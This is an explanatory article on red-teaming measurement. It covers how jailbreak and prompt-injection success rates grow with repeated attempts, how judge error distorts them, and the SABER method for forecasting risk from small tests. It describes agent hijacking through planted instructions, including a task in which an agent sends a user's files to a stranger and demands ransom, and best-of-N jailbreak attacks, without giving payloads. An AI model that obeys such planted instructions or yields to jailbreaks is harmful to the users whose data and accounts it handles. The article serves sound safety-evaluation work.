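# Red-teaming budgets and the underestimation of AI model risk

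## What red-teaming measures and what a budget is

AI red teaming is the practice of attacking an AI system to find out how it fails. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the term to the US military, which by the 1960s had a "red team" representing the Soviet Union and a "blue team" representing the United States. Computer security later adopted the term. A US presidential executive order on AI defined AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", but this definition does not specify how hard testers should look.

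Most of the systems in question are large language models, which developers train to refuse harmful requests. Red teams increasingly report their results as the percentage of attacks that succeeded, and developers publish these percentages in the system cards that accompany new models. The percentage depends on how often and how skilfully the testers tried. People who attack the model after its release may try far more often or with more skill, in which case the published percentage understates what they can achieve.

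### From a request to a score

A test begins with a set of requests, each a harmful task that an attacker tries to get the model to carry out, such as writing a letter that falsely accuses someone to their employer. If the model is an agent, meaning it acts through tools like email or a browser, the task may be an action, for example sending private files to a stranger.

In one attempt, the tester sends a prompt, either the bare request or a version altered by an attack method, and the model answers. A judge, either a person or another model, then records a 1 if the answer counts as a failure of the model's safeguards and a 0 if it doesn't.

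The attack success rate at N, written ASR@N, is the share of requests on which at least one of N attempts succeeds. ASR@1 is the single-attempt rate. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, define ASR@N using a score s(i,j), which is 1 if attempt j at request i succeeds. For each of K requests, they combine the N scores with a logical "or", so one success is enough. They then average over the requests and take the expected value.

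In an invented example, a tester makes 10 attempts at each of 50 requests, and the judge flags 20 of the 500 answers. The estimate of ASR@1 is 20/500, or 4%. ASR@10 depends on how the 20 flagged answers are spread across the requests. It is 40% if they come from 20 different requests, but 4% if they are all 10 answers to each of two requests. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the term "attack success rate" obscures this because it sounds like a share of attacks but is a share of attack goals.

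### Whose number is it?

Feng and colleagues treat attack success rate (ASR) as a property of a particular combination of attacker, victim model and judge, although people tend to quote it as a property of the model alone. Changing any of the three can change the ASR a lot.

The judge may be the least obvious of them. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks against three open-weight models on 50 requests and scored the results in several ways. One translation-based attack had a success rate of 96.0% when the judge only checked that the answer contained no stock refusal phrase. The rate was 2.7% when the judge was a language model instructed to rate how specific and convincing the answer was. Much of the gap arose because answers only translated the request back into English, as 31 of the 50 final answers reviewed for one model did.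 A third judge, a trained classifier, was more lenient than the language model on the translation attack, scoring it at 62.7%, but stricter on another attack, which it scored at zero and the language model scored at 37.3%. A reader therefore can't correct for the choice of judge by assuming that one is always stricter.

Chouldechova and colleagues put the effect of judge error into a formula. Let α be the true single-attempt success rate, TPR the share of real failures that the judge catches, and FPR the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. The expected measurement is then

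ASR@1 = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

In their example, two systems both truly fail half the time, and the judge is right on 80% of the answers from each, yet the measured failure rates are 60% and 46%. A TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% on the first system, and 76% and 16% on the second, would produce these rates. A judge can therefore be equally accurate on two systems and still make one look less safe than the other. For a very safe model, with α close to zero, the measured rate is little more than the judge's false positives.

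The attack matters just as much. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet against hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in data that the agent will read. In CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers then developed new attacks for the same model and tried them on tasks they had held back, and the best of these attacks succeeded 81% of the time.

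A red-teaming result should be reported with the product in which the model was tested, because the same weights behave differently in different products. According to Anthropic figures reported by VentureBeat, none of 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

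Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, list what a safety test has to state before anyone can interpret its score:

- which behaviours count as harmful
- what the attacker can see and use
- how many attempts the attacker gets, and when the attempts stop
- how the judge treats refusals and half-answers
- what the safeguards cost in refusals of harmless requests
- which version of the model, with which settings and tools, was under test

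Leave one out, they argue, and two rates that look comparable may be estimates of different things.

### What goes into a budget

An evaluation budget is the effort an evaluator puts into a test. Making n attempts at each of K requests takes K × n attempts in total, which use tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), time and money. The budget also includes the evaluator's skill and access to the model, which are harder to quantify. Access can mean the public interface only, a version of the model without its safeguards, or the full model weights.

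These dimensions do not convert into one another at any fixed rate. Nguyen and colleagues note that equal numbers of answers need not mean equal computation: one attack in their study went through 250 rounds of optimisation to produce the single answer that counted for each request, while another used one ready-made template. Equal hours also amount to different tests when testers have different access and resources. Feffer and colleagues examined six red-teaming exercises on models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, and found that crowdsourced testers had limited time and used the public interface. Some repeatedly produced one kind of harm because it was easy, which may have left harder kinds untested. Subject-matter experts had fewer limits on time and computing power, and sometimes received a version of the model without safety guardrails.

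One question Feffer and colleagues want every red team to answer is whether its resources realistically mirror the adversary's. Answering it requires distinguishing three quantities that are all called "attempts" or "queries".

An evaluator makes K × n attempts spread over K requests, while an attacker makes N attempts at the one request they care about. Suppose an evaluator makes 10 attempts at each of 200 requests, 2,000 in all, and an attacker later makes 500 attempts at one of them. The attacker has made a quarter as many attempts as the evaluator overall, but 50 times as many at that request. N should therefore be compared with n, the evaluator's attempts per request, rather than the total, K × n.

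Deployment volume, M, is the total number of requests that users send over some period. Most of these users are not attacking the model, but rare failures add up across their requests. At one failure per million requests, 10 million requests produce ten failures on average, even if no one makes repeated attempts. Conversely, Ulurmak and Kurban warn that a high success rate for a determined attacker who adapts does not necessarily describe the risk to ordinary users.

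The total number of attempts in an evaluation is easily confused with the number one attacker might make on a single request. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. That is roughly 19,000 attempts per model, which makes it a very large evaluation. But each participant averaged only about 600 attempts, spread over various models and scenarios, and one person with a script could make more than that on a single request.

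### The simplest calculation

How much difference do more attempts make? Let p be the per-request success probability, the chance that one attempt at a given request succeeds, for a fixed attack, model and judge. An attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all N of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N, and the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

When p is 1%, a single attempt almost always fails, but 100 attempts with the same attack have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

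| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |

While N × p is small, the chance grows almost in proportion to the number of attempts. It reaches about 63% when N equals 1/p, then levels off as it approaches 100%.

Repeating a request can raise the measured success rate even without an attack method. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2, an older open-weight model, their 50 requests in plain wording. In the main benchmark, none of the judges found a success. When they collected 100 answers to each request at ordinary settings, the language-model judge found at least one success for half of the requests. This result calls for some caution, because the 100 answers included incoherent and unrelated ones, and the judge could be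 wrong about any of them. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers, with independent errors, has an 87% chance of raising at least one false alarm in 100 harmless answers.

Real tests depart from the formula in two ways. Requests differ, so no single p describes a whole test set, and attempts are not always independent. Near-copies of one prompt tend to fail together, whereas an attacker who learns from each refusal may do better with every try. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark of prompt injection, the class of attack that includes agent hijacking, in which one attempt against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. From that rate, the formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%, so the formula's estimate was fairly close at ten attempts but much too high at 100.

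### Three uses of a result

How much this matters depends on what the result is for. Feffer and colleagues found that the purpose of red-teaming exercises is often vague, which is a problem because the common purposes require different budgets.

One purpose of red-teaming is to find faults and fix them. A single successful attack is enough for this, and Chouldechova and colleagues call it an "existence proof". The 13-model competition served this purpose well, since participants found at least one successful attack against every model. Testers find more faults with more effort, and they don't need to know the failure rate. Their search doesn't give a reliable rate either, because they change what they try as they discover what works. Ulurmak and Kurban note that such a search gives no estimate of how common failures are without a model of how the attacks were sampled.

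A comparison of models or attacks must use the same requests, judge and number of attempts for each. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes one in which attackers had 15 attempts against each model. They succeeded with a probability of 2.0% against Claude Opus 5 and 16.5% against Muse Spark, the most robust model from any other developer. The single-attempt rate for Opus 5 was 0.2%, and comparing that with Muse Spark's 15-attempt rate would have made the ratio between the models look ten times larger. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison in which one attack scored 89% and another 31%, but the first was allowed 392 answers per request and the second only one. An attack with a 1% chance of success per answer would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 answers.

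Even when two attacks are given the same number of attempts, their ranking can depend on that number. Feng and colleagues compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini and found that the one with the lower ASR@1 had the higher success rate by 15 attempts. Company documents often don't include the results readers would need to check for such reversals. A table VentureBeat compiled in spring 2026 shows Anthropic reporting prompt-injection results at several attempt counts for Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI giving a single score for GPT-5.5, and Google publishing no such evaluation for its Gemini 3 models.

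The most demanding use of red teaming is to support a claim that a model is safe enough to release. The claim has to hold for people outside the test, whose budgets the evaluator did not choose, and a low ASR@1 alone cannot establish that. Even a test with no failures is compatible with a failure rate above zero. Feffer and colleagues worry that red teaming, offered as an answer to every regulatory concern, verges on "security theater". Whether a particular safety claim deserves that label depends largely on how much effort went into the testing. How far does a failure rate measured with a limited budget understate the risk from people who try more often, or with more skill, than the testers did? And how large a budget does an evaluator need, and how should it be spent, for the result to support a decision about the model?

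## How attack success grows with repeated attempts

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^N describes repeated attempts at one request. ASR@N is an average over many requests, so its curve can be very different from the curve for any single request. This is one reason the formula predicted a 99% success rate for 100 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 when the measured rate was 63%.

### Two models with the same single-attempt rate

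Suppose a tester sends the same 100 requests to two models. Against model A, every request has a 1% chance of success per attempt. Against model B, ten requests have a 10% chance and the other 90 have a 0.01% chance. Both models have an ASR@1 of about 1%, but their success rates soon diverge as the tester repeats the requests.

| Attempts per request | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
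| Model A | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Model B | 1% | 6.6% | 11% | 19% | 67% |

After 100 attempts per request, the attacker has succeeded on nearly all of B's ten easy requests and about one of the 90 hard ones. B's curve then rises slowly, because only hard requests remain and each takes thousands of attempts. A tester who stopped at 1,000 attempts might think the curve was levelling off at around 20%, but by 10,000 attempts it reaches 67%.

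Within 100 attempts, an attacker will almost certainly succeed on an easy request in B but has a 1% chance on a hard one, so B's average doesn't describe any of its requests.

Unequal probabilities always lower the curve. Because (1 − p)^N is a convex function of p, its average over the requests is at least as large as its value at the average p. So if attempts are independent, putting ASR@1 into the formula as though every request had that probability gives an upper limit on ASR@N. This limit can be far above the true value. For model B at 100 attempts, the limit is 64% and the true value is 11%.

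A small test barely distinguishes the two models. With 10 attempts per request, the tester should expect about ten successes against either model, spread over nine or ten different requests for A and six or seven for B. With 100 attempts per request, the tester should expect about 100 successes against either model, but spread over 63 requests for A and 11 for B.

### Why the average can follow a power law

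Real test sets contain many levels of difficulty, and their average curves turn out to be surprisingly regular. Brown and colleagues (2024) found the regularity in *Large Language Monkeys*, where models made repeated attempts at mathematics and coding problems, and Hughes and colleagues (2024) found it for attacks on models in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. In both cases, the average success rate approximately followed

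−log(ASR@N) ≈ a × N^(−b),

where a and b are positive constants that depend on the model and the tasks. A relation like this, with N raised to a fixed power, is a power law.

When ASR@N is close to 100%, −log(ASR@N) nearly equals the share of requests on which the attacker has not succeeded. Under the power law, this share shrinks by the same factor each time the number of attempts grows tenfold. If b is 0.3, ten times as many attempts cut the share roughly in half.

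On a single request, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially, much faster than a power law. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that all of them fail halves with every 69 further attempts. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, asked how a power law can arise across many requests when the chance of repeated failure on each one falls exponentially.

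The average success rate across requests rises slowly with repeated attempts if many requests have a very small probability of success, p, on each attempt. This happens even though the chance of failing every attempt on a given request falls exponentially. After N attempts, the attacker has mostly succeeded on requests where p is well above 1/N and mostly failed where it is well below, so the remaining failure rate depends on how many requests have a p below about 1/N.

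Schaeffer and colleagues make this precise with two theorems. Let f(p) be the density of success probabilities, meaning how thickly the requests cluster around each value of p. The first theorem starts from the density. If it follows a power law near zero,

f(p) ≈ C × p^(b−1),

then for large N the average follows one too:

−log(ASR@N) ≈ C × Γ(b) × N^(−b).

Here C is a positive constant and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers. This follows because (1 − p)^N is close to e^(−Np) for small p, and the integral of C × p^(b−1) × e^(−Np) over all positive p is exactly C × Γ(b) × N^(−b).

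The second theorem runs the other way. If −log(ASR@N) ≈ A × N^(−b) for large N, then under mild regularity assumptions the density near zero must be

f(p) ≈ (A / Γ(b)) × p^(b−1).

The exponent b therefore measures how common very hard requests are. At b = 1, the requests are spread evenly near zero. Below 1, they pile up there, and a smaller b means a slower rise in the success rate. Feng and colleagues derive a matching law for one family of densities and use it to predict success at large N. Their formula also implies that risk grows more slowly when the exponent is small, although they remark that a small exponent means rapidly growing risk.

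To test the explanation, Schaeffer and colleagues used attack data from Hughes and colleagues. The data cover 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and models from the Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3 families that were current in 2024. For each request, the probability that every attempt failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts. With one exception, the success probabilities were also concentrated near zero in the way the theorems require.

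The exception was Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model. The attack succeeded on every request within the permitted number of attempts, so there was no tail of very hard requests, and the average success rate rose faster than any power law. This is good evidence that such a tail produces the power law seen in the other models.

The theorems describe a continuous spread of probabilities and an unlimited number of attempts. A real test set has a hardest request, and if attacks on that request can succeed at all, the curve eventually becomes exponential. If some requests have a success probability of exactly zero, the curve levels off below 100%. A test with n attempts per request can't show which will happen, because it can barely distinguish a probability of zero from one well below 1/n. The power law is therefore best read as a description of the measured range.

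### Published figures for recent systems

Most of the published multi-attempt figures for newer systems concern prompt injection. The Decoder reported results for Claude Opus 4.5 at 1, 10 and 100 attempts, which give values of −log(ASR@N), using natural logarithms, of 3.06, 1.09 and 0.46. These values fall by a factor of 2.8 over the first tenfold increase in attempts and 2.4 over the second, whereas an exact power law would give equal factors. If all attempts had been independent with the same probability of success, the factors would have been 3.2 and 118. Three points can't establish a power law, but these are far from what the formula for independent attempts predicts.

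CAISI's hijacking evaluation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet shows the same slow growth on a much smaller set of tasks. CAISI staff tried to make the agent carry out five malicious tasks, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80% when they tried each attack 25 times. If each attempt had a 57% chance of success on every task, two attempts would have been enough to pass 80%.

The five tasks differed greatly in difficulty and potential harm. One was to send a harmless email to an untrusted recipient. Another was to send the user's files to a stranger, delete the originals and demand a ransom. An average over the five tasks gives both equal weight. CAISI points out that data theft should not be ignored despite its low success rate, because a single success would do so much damage.

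Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026, contains some of the most detailed figures for recent models. Anthropic built one of the card's benchmarks with the security company Gray Swan, government institutes and other developers. It has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks taken from a public competition. The last column below gives the formula's prediction if every attempt has the single-attempt success rate.

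| Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts | 15 attempts, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 38% |

The formula overestimates attack success for all three models, most of all for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's most capable model in the comparison. Sol's attack success rate is about 15 times that of Opus 5 after one attempt and about 10 times after 15 attempts, although the first ratio is rough because Opus 5's rate of 0.2% is rounded. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards and the others through their public interfaces, which may have included such safeguards.

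This benchmark replaced an older one on which Claude models had come close to the best possible score. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic had published results on the older benchmark at 1, 10 and 100 attempts. On the new one, Anthropic reports results at 1, 10 and 15 attempts. The new benchmark is better at separating strong models after a few attempts, but the reported results don't show how attack success grows beyond 15.

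The system card reports tests with larger numbers of attempts, using an automated attacker that Gray Swan trained on the same scenarios against earlier models. Anthropic calls this setting deliberately permissive because real attackers rarely know the target that well. A separate browser test uses attacks by professional red teamers. The card gives both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success. The figures below are for Opus 5 without added safeguards, reasoning at length before acting.

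| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 (33%) |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 (7%) |
| Browser use | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 (9%) |

The coding and computer-use results resemble models A and B. Attempts succeeded at almost the same rate in both settings, but after 200 attempts the attacker had succeeded in a third of the coding scenarios and only one of the computer-use scenarios. The 0.54% success rate for computer use amounts to about 15 successes in 2,800 attempts, all in that one scenario, where about 7.5% of attempts succeeded. In coding, about 45 successes were spread over 13 scenarios.

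With only 14 scenarios, each one changes the success rate by about seven percentage points. The rates of 78.6% and 57.1% that VentureBeat gave for Opus 4.6 after 200 attempts match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14. More attempts at the same 14 scenarios make the estimate for each one more precise, but they don't measure how often attacks succeed in other scenarios.

Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker covers some newer models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. These rates are all at N = 15, and a rate at a single N can't show how quickly the risk grows with more attempts. A model at 2.3%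 could have a few weak scenarios and many solid ones, or a small weakness in all of them.

### How rankings reverse

The success curves of two attacks can cross if they have different shapes. Suppose attack X always succeeds on 20% of requests and never on the rest, while attack Y has a 2% chance of success on each attempt at any request. With one attempt per request, X's success rate is ten times Y's. Y overtakes X at the twelfth attempt and reaches 87% by the hundredth, while X remains at 20%.

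Feng and colleagues found that, on GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that makes random changes to the prompt overtook one that uses a specially trained model within 15 attempts. After 1,000 attempts at each of the same 159 HarmBench requests, the random attack had succeeded on 92.6% of them and the trained attack on 75.2%. With a second judge, the rates were 88.6% and 72.2%, so the large gap at 1,000 attempts doesn't depend on the choice of judge.

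Which attack is stronger depends on the model under attack. Against Llama 3.1 8B, the trained attack reached 100% success at 1,000 attempts and the random attack reached 97.6%, as scored by the first judge. The trained attack was built using a close relative of that model, which may explain its advantage there. An evaluator who picks the strongest attack from a single-attempt comparison, or from results on another model, may therefore run the expensive large-N test with the weaker attack.

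Gaps between models can also shrink as attempts accumulate. In Anthropic's browser test, single attempts succeeded 3.70% of the time against Opus 5 and 0.93% against Claude Sonnet 5, a fourfold difference. After ten attempts per scenario, the attackers had succeeded at least once in 11 of the 129 scenarios against Opus 5 and in 9 against Sonnet 5. Successes against Opus 5 were more concentrated, with about 48 spread over 11 scenarios, compared with about 12 over 9 scenarios for Sonnet 5.

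Whether a safeguard appears to help can also depend on the measure used. In the coding test, Anthropic added a filter that inspects incoming data for planted instructions. With the filter, the share of successful attempts against Claude Mythos 5 fell slightly, from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 to 11 out of 40. With counts this small, the rise may well be chance.

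Model rankings can change with the type of attack as well as the number of attempts. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that Cisco researchers found 15 models ranked differently under single prompts than in conversations where the attacker continued after a refusal.

### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a comparison of success rates must meet two conditions. The underlying quantities must make sense to compare, which they call conceptual coherence. Each measured rate must also be a valid measurement of its quantity.

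They illustrate the first condition with a medical trial. Comparing three-year survival under an old treatment with two-year survival under a new one would be unsound however many patients took part. Comparing the rate of success in one attempt with the rate of at least one success in 392 attempts has the same flaw. The two rates measure different things, and more data would only make each one more precise.

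Chouldechova and colleagues revisited a large published comparison of 17 attack methods to see how much repeated attempts can matter. The original researchers gave the attacks around 50 attempts per request but gave the baseline, the request in plain wording, only one. They tested the baseline with 50 attempts too, against Llama 2 7B with settings that made its answers vary a lot, and the baseline succeeded on 83% of requests. The best of the 17 attacks had scored 88%, and most of the others below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that much of the apparent power of the attacks came from repetition. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new attack show that it beats repeated sampling of the plain request.

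The second condition can fail because some of the requests are not clearly harmful. In the same comparison, the supposedly harmful requests included a question about how adult websites' paid subscriptions work. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two that were clearly allowed. There is little reason for a model to refuse such requests, so attempts are likely to succeed the first time. These requests raise the whole curve and make its later growth look smaller, but they provide no evidence about the model's safeguards.

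Two models' results may not be comparable even when testers use the same requests and the same N. Anthropic warns that, on its 28-scenario benchmark, the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro are not directly comparable with the others, because participants in the competition that supplied the attacks had been attacking that model. Fifteen attempts are a harder test for a model when the attacks were developed partly against it than when they were developed against other models.

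Ulurmak and Kurban recommend reporting results at attempt counts fixed in advance. Because success curves can cross, this prevents evaluators from later choosing the count that favours their model or attack. Readers can rarely correct a mismatched comparison because, as Chouldechova and colleagues note, doing so usually requires detailed records of individual attempts. The existing records were insufficient for their reanalysis, so they had to run new experiments.

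### Attempts that repeat each other

Attack success can grow slowly because requests differ, but also because the attempts at a single request are too similar. If a model always gave the same answer to the same prompt, resending the prompt would not help, and ASR@100 would equal ASR@1.

In an experiment with two Llama 2 models, Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of 100 requests 49 times at each of 49 settings, including different temperatures, which control how much a model's answers vary. The single-attempt success rate stayed around 20% at all but the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts rose with temperature. At low temperatures, many requests had a success probability of practically zero, so repeating them was useless. At higher temperatures, the probability fell for many requests, but more of them had a small chance of success on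 each attempt, which could add up to a large chance over 49 attempts.

The wording of the prompt matters in the same way. Suppose that 5% of the possible versions of a prompt always work against a given request and the other 95% never do. An attacker who picks one version and sends it 100 times has a 5% chance of success. Sending ten versions ten times each raises the chance to 40%, and sending 100 different versions once each raises it to 99.4%. All three attackers make 100 attempts with the same single-attempt success rate, but only the last gets the full benefit of 100 independent attempts. Real versions rarely work either always or never, and an attacker who sends near-copies will usually have a chance of success between these extremes.

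CAISI staff ran each attack 25 times, so the rise in the success rate from 57% to 80% came from variation in the agent's behaviour under the same attack. It doesn't show what 25 different attacks would have achieved. Anthropic reduced repetition in its 28-scenario benchmark by removing duplicate attacks before selecting the final 1,130.

An average success curve can flatten because some requests are hard or because the attempts were too alike, and an evaluator can't tell which from the curve alone. If the requests are hard, the flat curve correctly describes what that attack can do, but if the attempts were near-copies, an attacker with more varied prompts could do much better with the same number of attempts. An evaluator can check by recording which version of the prompt each attempt used. If successes on a request cluster in a few versions, the number of versions is a better measure of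 the test's size than the number of attempts.

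## Predicting success at many attempts from a small test

To measure ASR@1,000 accurately, Feng and colleagues made 10,000 attempts at each of 159 requests, or 1.59 million attempts for each combination of attack, model and judge. An evaluator who can make only 100 attempts per request has to use those results to predict the success rate at larger numbers of attempts.

### Why the obvious estimate is too low

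The obvious method is to take the share of successful attempts at each request, use it as p in 1 − (1 − p)^N, and average the results over the requests. This estimate is too low on average.

If a request has a true p of 1%, all 100 attempts at it fail in 37% of tests. The evaluator then estimates p as zero, and the formula gives a 0% chance of success for any number of attempts. In the other 63% of tests, at least one attempt succeeds, and the formula gives almost 100% for N = 1,000. The expected prediction is therefore about 63%, but the true chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is over 99.99%. For a request with a p of 0.1%, the expected prediction is under 10% and the true chance is 63%.

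The cause is that 1 − (1 − p)^N is a concave function of p, rising steeply near zero and then flattening. The observed share of successes is right on average, but an underestimate lowers the prediction by more than an equal overestimate raises it. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, note the same downward bias in tests of reasoning ability. Putting a single average p into the formula causes the opposite error because it ignores real differences between requests, whereas using each request's observed rate treats differences due to luck as real.

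When N is much larger than n, the obvious method adds little to the test result. The predicted success rate is nearly 100% for requests with at least one success in the test and 0% for the others, so the predicted ASR@1,000 is close to the measured ASR@100. In effect, the evaluator assumes that the curve goes flat where the test stopped. Feng and colleagues say that the original work on best-of-N attacks used an equivalent approximation.

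For values of N up to n, there is an unbiased alternative. If s of the n attempts at a request succeeded, the estimate is

1 − C(n − s, N) / C(n, N),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is the chance that N attempts picked at random from the n include a success. One success in 100 attempts, for example, gives 10% for N = 10. The formula has no meaning when N exceeds n, and from there on every prediction needs an assumption about the requests that had no successes.

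### How SABER works

Feng and colleagues call their method SABER, short for scaling-aware best-of-N estimation of risk. It uses the results on all requests to interpret a lack of successes on any one of them. If many requests had one or two successes in 100 attempts, some of the requests with none probably have a p just under 1% rather than zero.

The evaluator first makes n attempts at each of K requests and counts the successes on each. The method then assumes that the success probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with density proportional to

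p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1).

The parameter α sets how the requests are spread near p = 0, and β does the same near p = 1. This α is the exponent b in the power-law theorems and is unrelated to the α in the formula for judge error.

The next step is to find the α and β that best fit the counts. Under a Beta distribution, the probability of s successes in n attempts is

C(n, s) × B(s + α, n − s + β) / B(α, β),

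where B is the beta function. Statisticians call this the beta-binomial distribution. The evaluator multiplies these probabilities over all requests and picks the α and β that make the product largest. A request with no successes now counts as evidence that its p is small, but not that it is zero. For the random-changes attack on GPT-4.1-mini, Feng and colleagues found an α of 0.37 and a β of 2.14. With these values, a request that survived 100 attempts has a 57% chance of giving way within the next 900, where the obvious method would put the chance at zero.

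Averaging (1 − p)^N over the fitted distribution gives a power law for large N:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α).

The evaluator could put α and β into this law directly. Feng and colleagues usually got better results by anchoring the forecast to the measured ASR@n. Writing the law once for N and once for n and dividing one by the other removes the constant in square brackets, and β with it:

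ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α.

Suppose a test gives an ASR@100 of 40% and an α of 0.3. At 1,000 attempts, (100/1,000)^0.3 is about 0.50, so the attacker should still be failing on half of the remaining 60% of requests, and ASR@1,000 is about 70%. Solving the same formula for N gives the number of attempts per request needed to reach a target rate τ:

N ≈ n × [(1 − ASR@n) / (1 − τ)]^(1/α).

For a target of 95%, this is 100 × 12^(1/0.3), or about 400,000 attempts. The forecasts change a lot with α, even with ASR@100 fixed at 40%:

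| α | ASR@1,000 | ASR@10,000 | Attempts per request to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 62% | 76% | 25 million |
| 0.3 | 70% | 85% | 400,000 |
| 0.5 | 81% | 94% | 14,400 |
| 1.0 | 94% | 99.4% | 1,200 |

A larger α means faster growth. Feng and colleagues say the opposite, but in their own data for GPT-4.1-mini, the random attack (α = 0.37) overtook the trained one (α = 0.16).

The required number of attempts is far more sensitive to errors in α than the success rate is. If the evaluator knows only that α lies between 0.25 and 0.35, the forecast for ASR@1,000 ranges from 66% to 73%, which is precise enough for most purposes, but the number of attempts needed to reach 95% ranges from about 120,000 to 2.1 million.

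Feng and colleagues compute a confidence interval for the anchored forecast by putting the two ends of the interval for α into the formula. This treats ASR@n as exact. With 159 requests, a measured rate of 40% has a standard error of about four percentage points as an estimate for other requests of the same kind, so the interval is too narrow for claims about requests outside the test set.

### How well it predicted

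Feng and colleagues tested SABER with three attacks, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B) and two judges on the 159 HarmBench requests. They drew 100 of the 10,000 attempts at each request, predicted ASR@1,000 from these, and compared the result with the value from the full set. They did this five times for each of the twelve combinations. Four of the results for GPT-4.1-mini show the range:

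| Attack and judge | Measured ASR@1,000 | Obvious method | SABER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained attack, first judge | 75.2% | 63.4% | 74.3% |
| Random changes, first judge | 92.6% | 77.2% | 89.4% |
| Random changes, second judge | 88.6% | 67.0% | 82.5% |
| Rewriting by a reasoning model, first judge | 100.0% | 97.5% | 99.7% |

Over all twelve combinations, SABER's mean error was 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for the obvious method. The paper's introduction gives 1.25 instead of 1.66, and a later passage gives 1.8 against 9.4 for what appears to be the same comparison. SABER's error is much lower in every version, but 1.66 and 12.04 are the figures to use because they match the averages of the twelve separate errors in the main results.

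The method also worked with very small tests when the target number of attempts was close to the number tested. From ten attempts per request, it predicted an ASR@50 of 93.1% for the rewriting attack. The measured value was 93.3%, and the obvious method predicted 70.6%.

It is less clear how well these results apply to a well-defended model. The measured ASR@1,000 was above 97% in half of the twelve combinations, so any forecast near 100% would have been accurate for those. The lowest value was 72%. Feng and colleagues did not test a frontier model, citing cost. On a model with an ASR@100 of 2%, a test with 159 requests would produce successes on about three of them, and the estimate of α would depend almost entirely on those three.

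Most of SABER's remaining errors also understate the risk. Its forecast was too low in nine of the twelve combinations and too high in two, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that it tends to underestimate.

The formula for the required number of attempts has been tested less thoroughly. From 200 attempts per request, it predicted that attackers would need 466, 382 and 197 attempts to reach 95% in three of the combinations. They actually needed 484, 320 and 223. These numbers are all less than two and a half times the original 200, so the results offer little support for an extrapolation like the one from 100 attempts to 400,000.

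### Fitting better and sampling where it counts

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) arrived at the same beta-binomial fit a few months earlier in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. It is the same measure as ASR@N, and they apply it to mathematics, programming and attacks.

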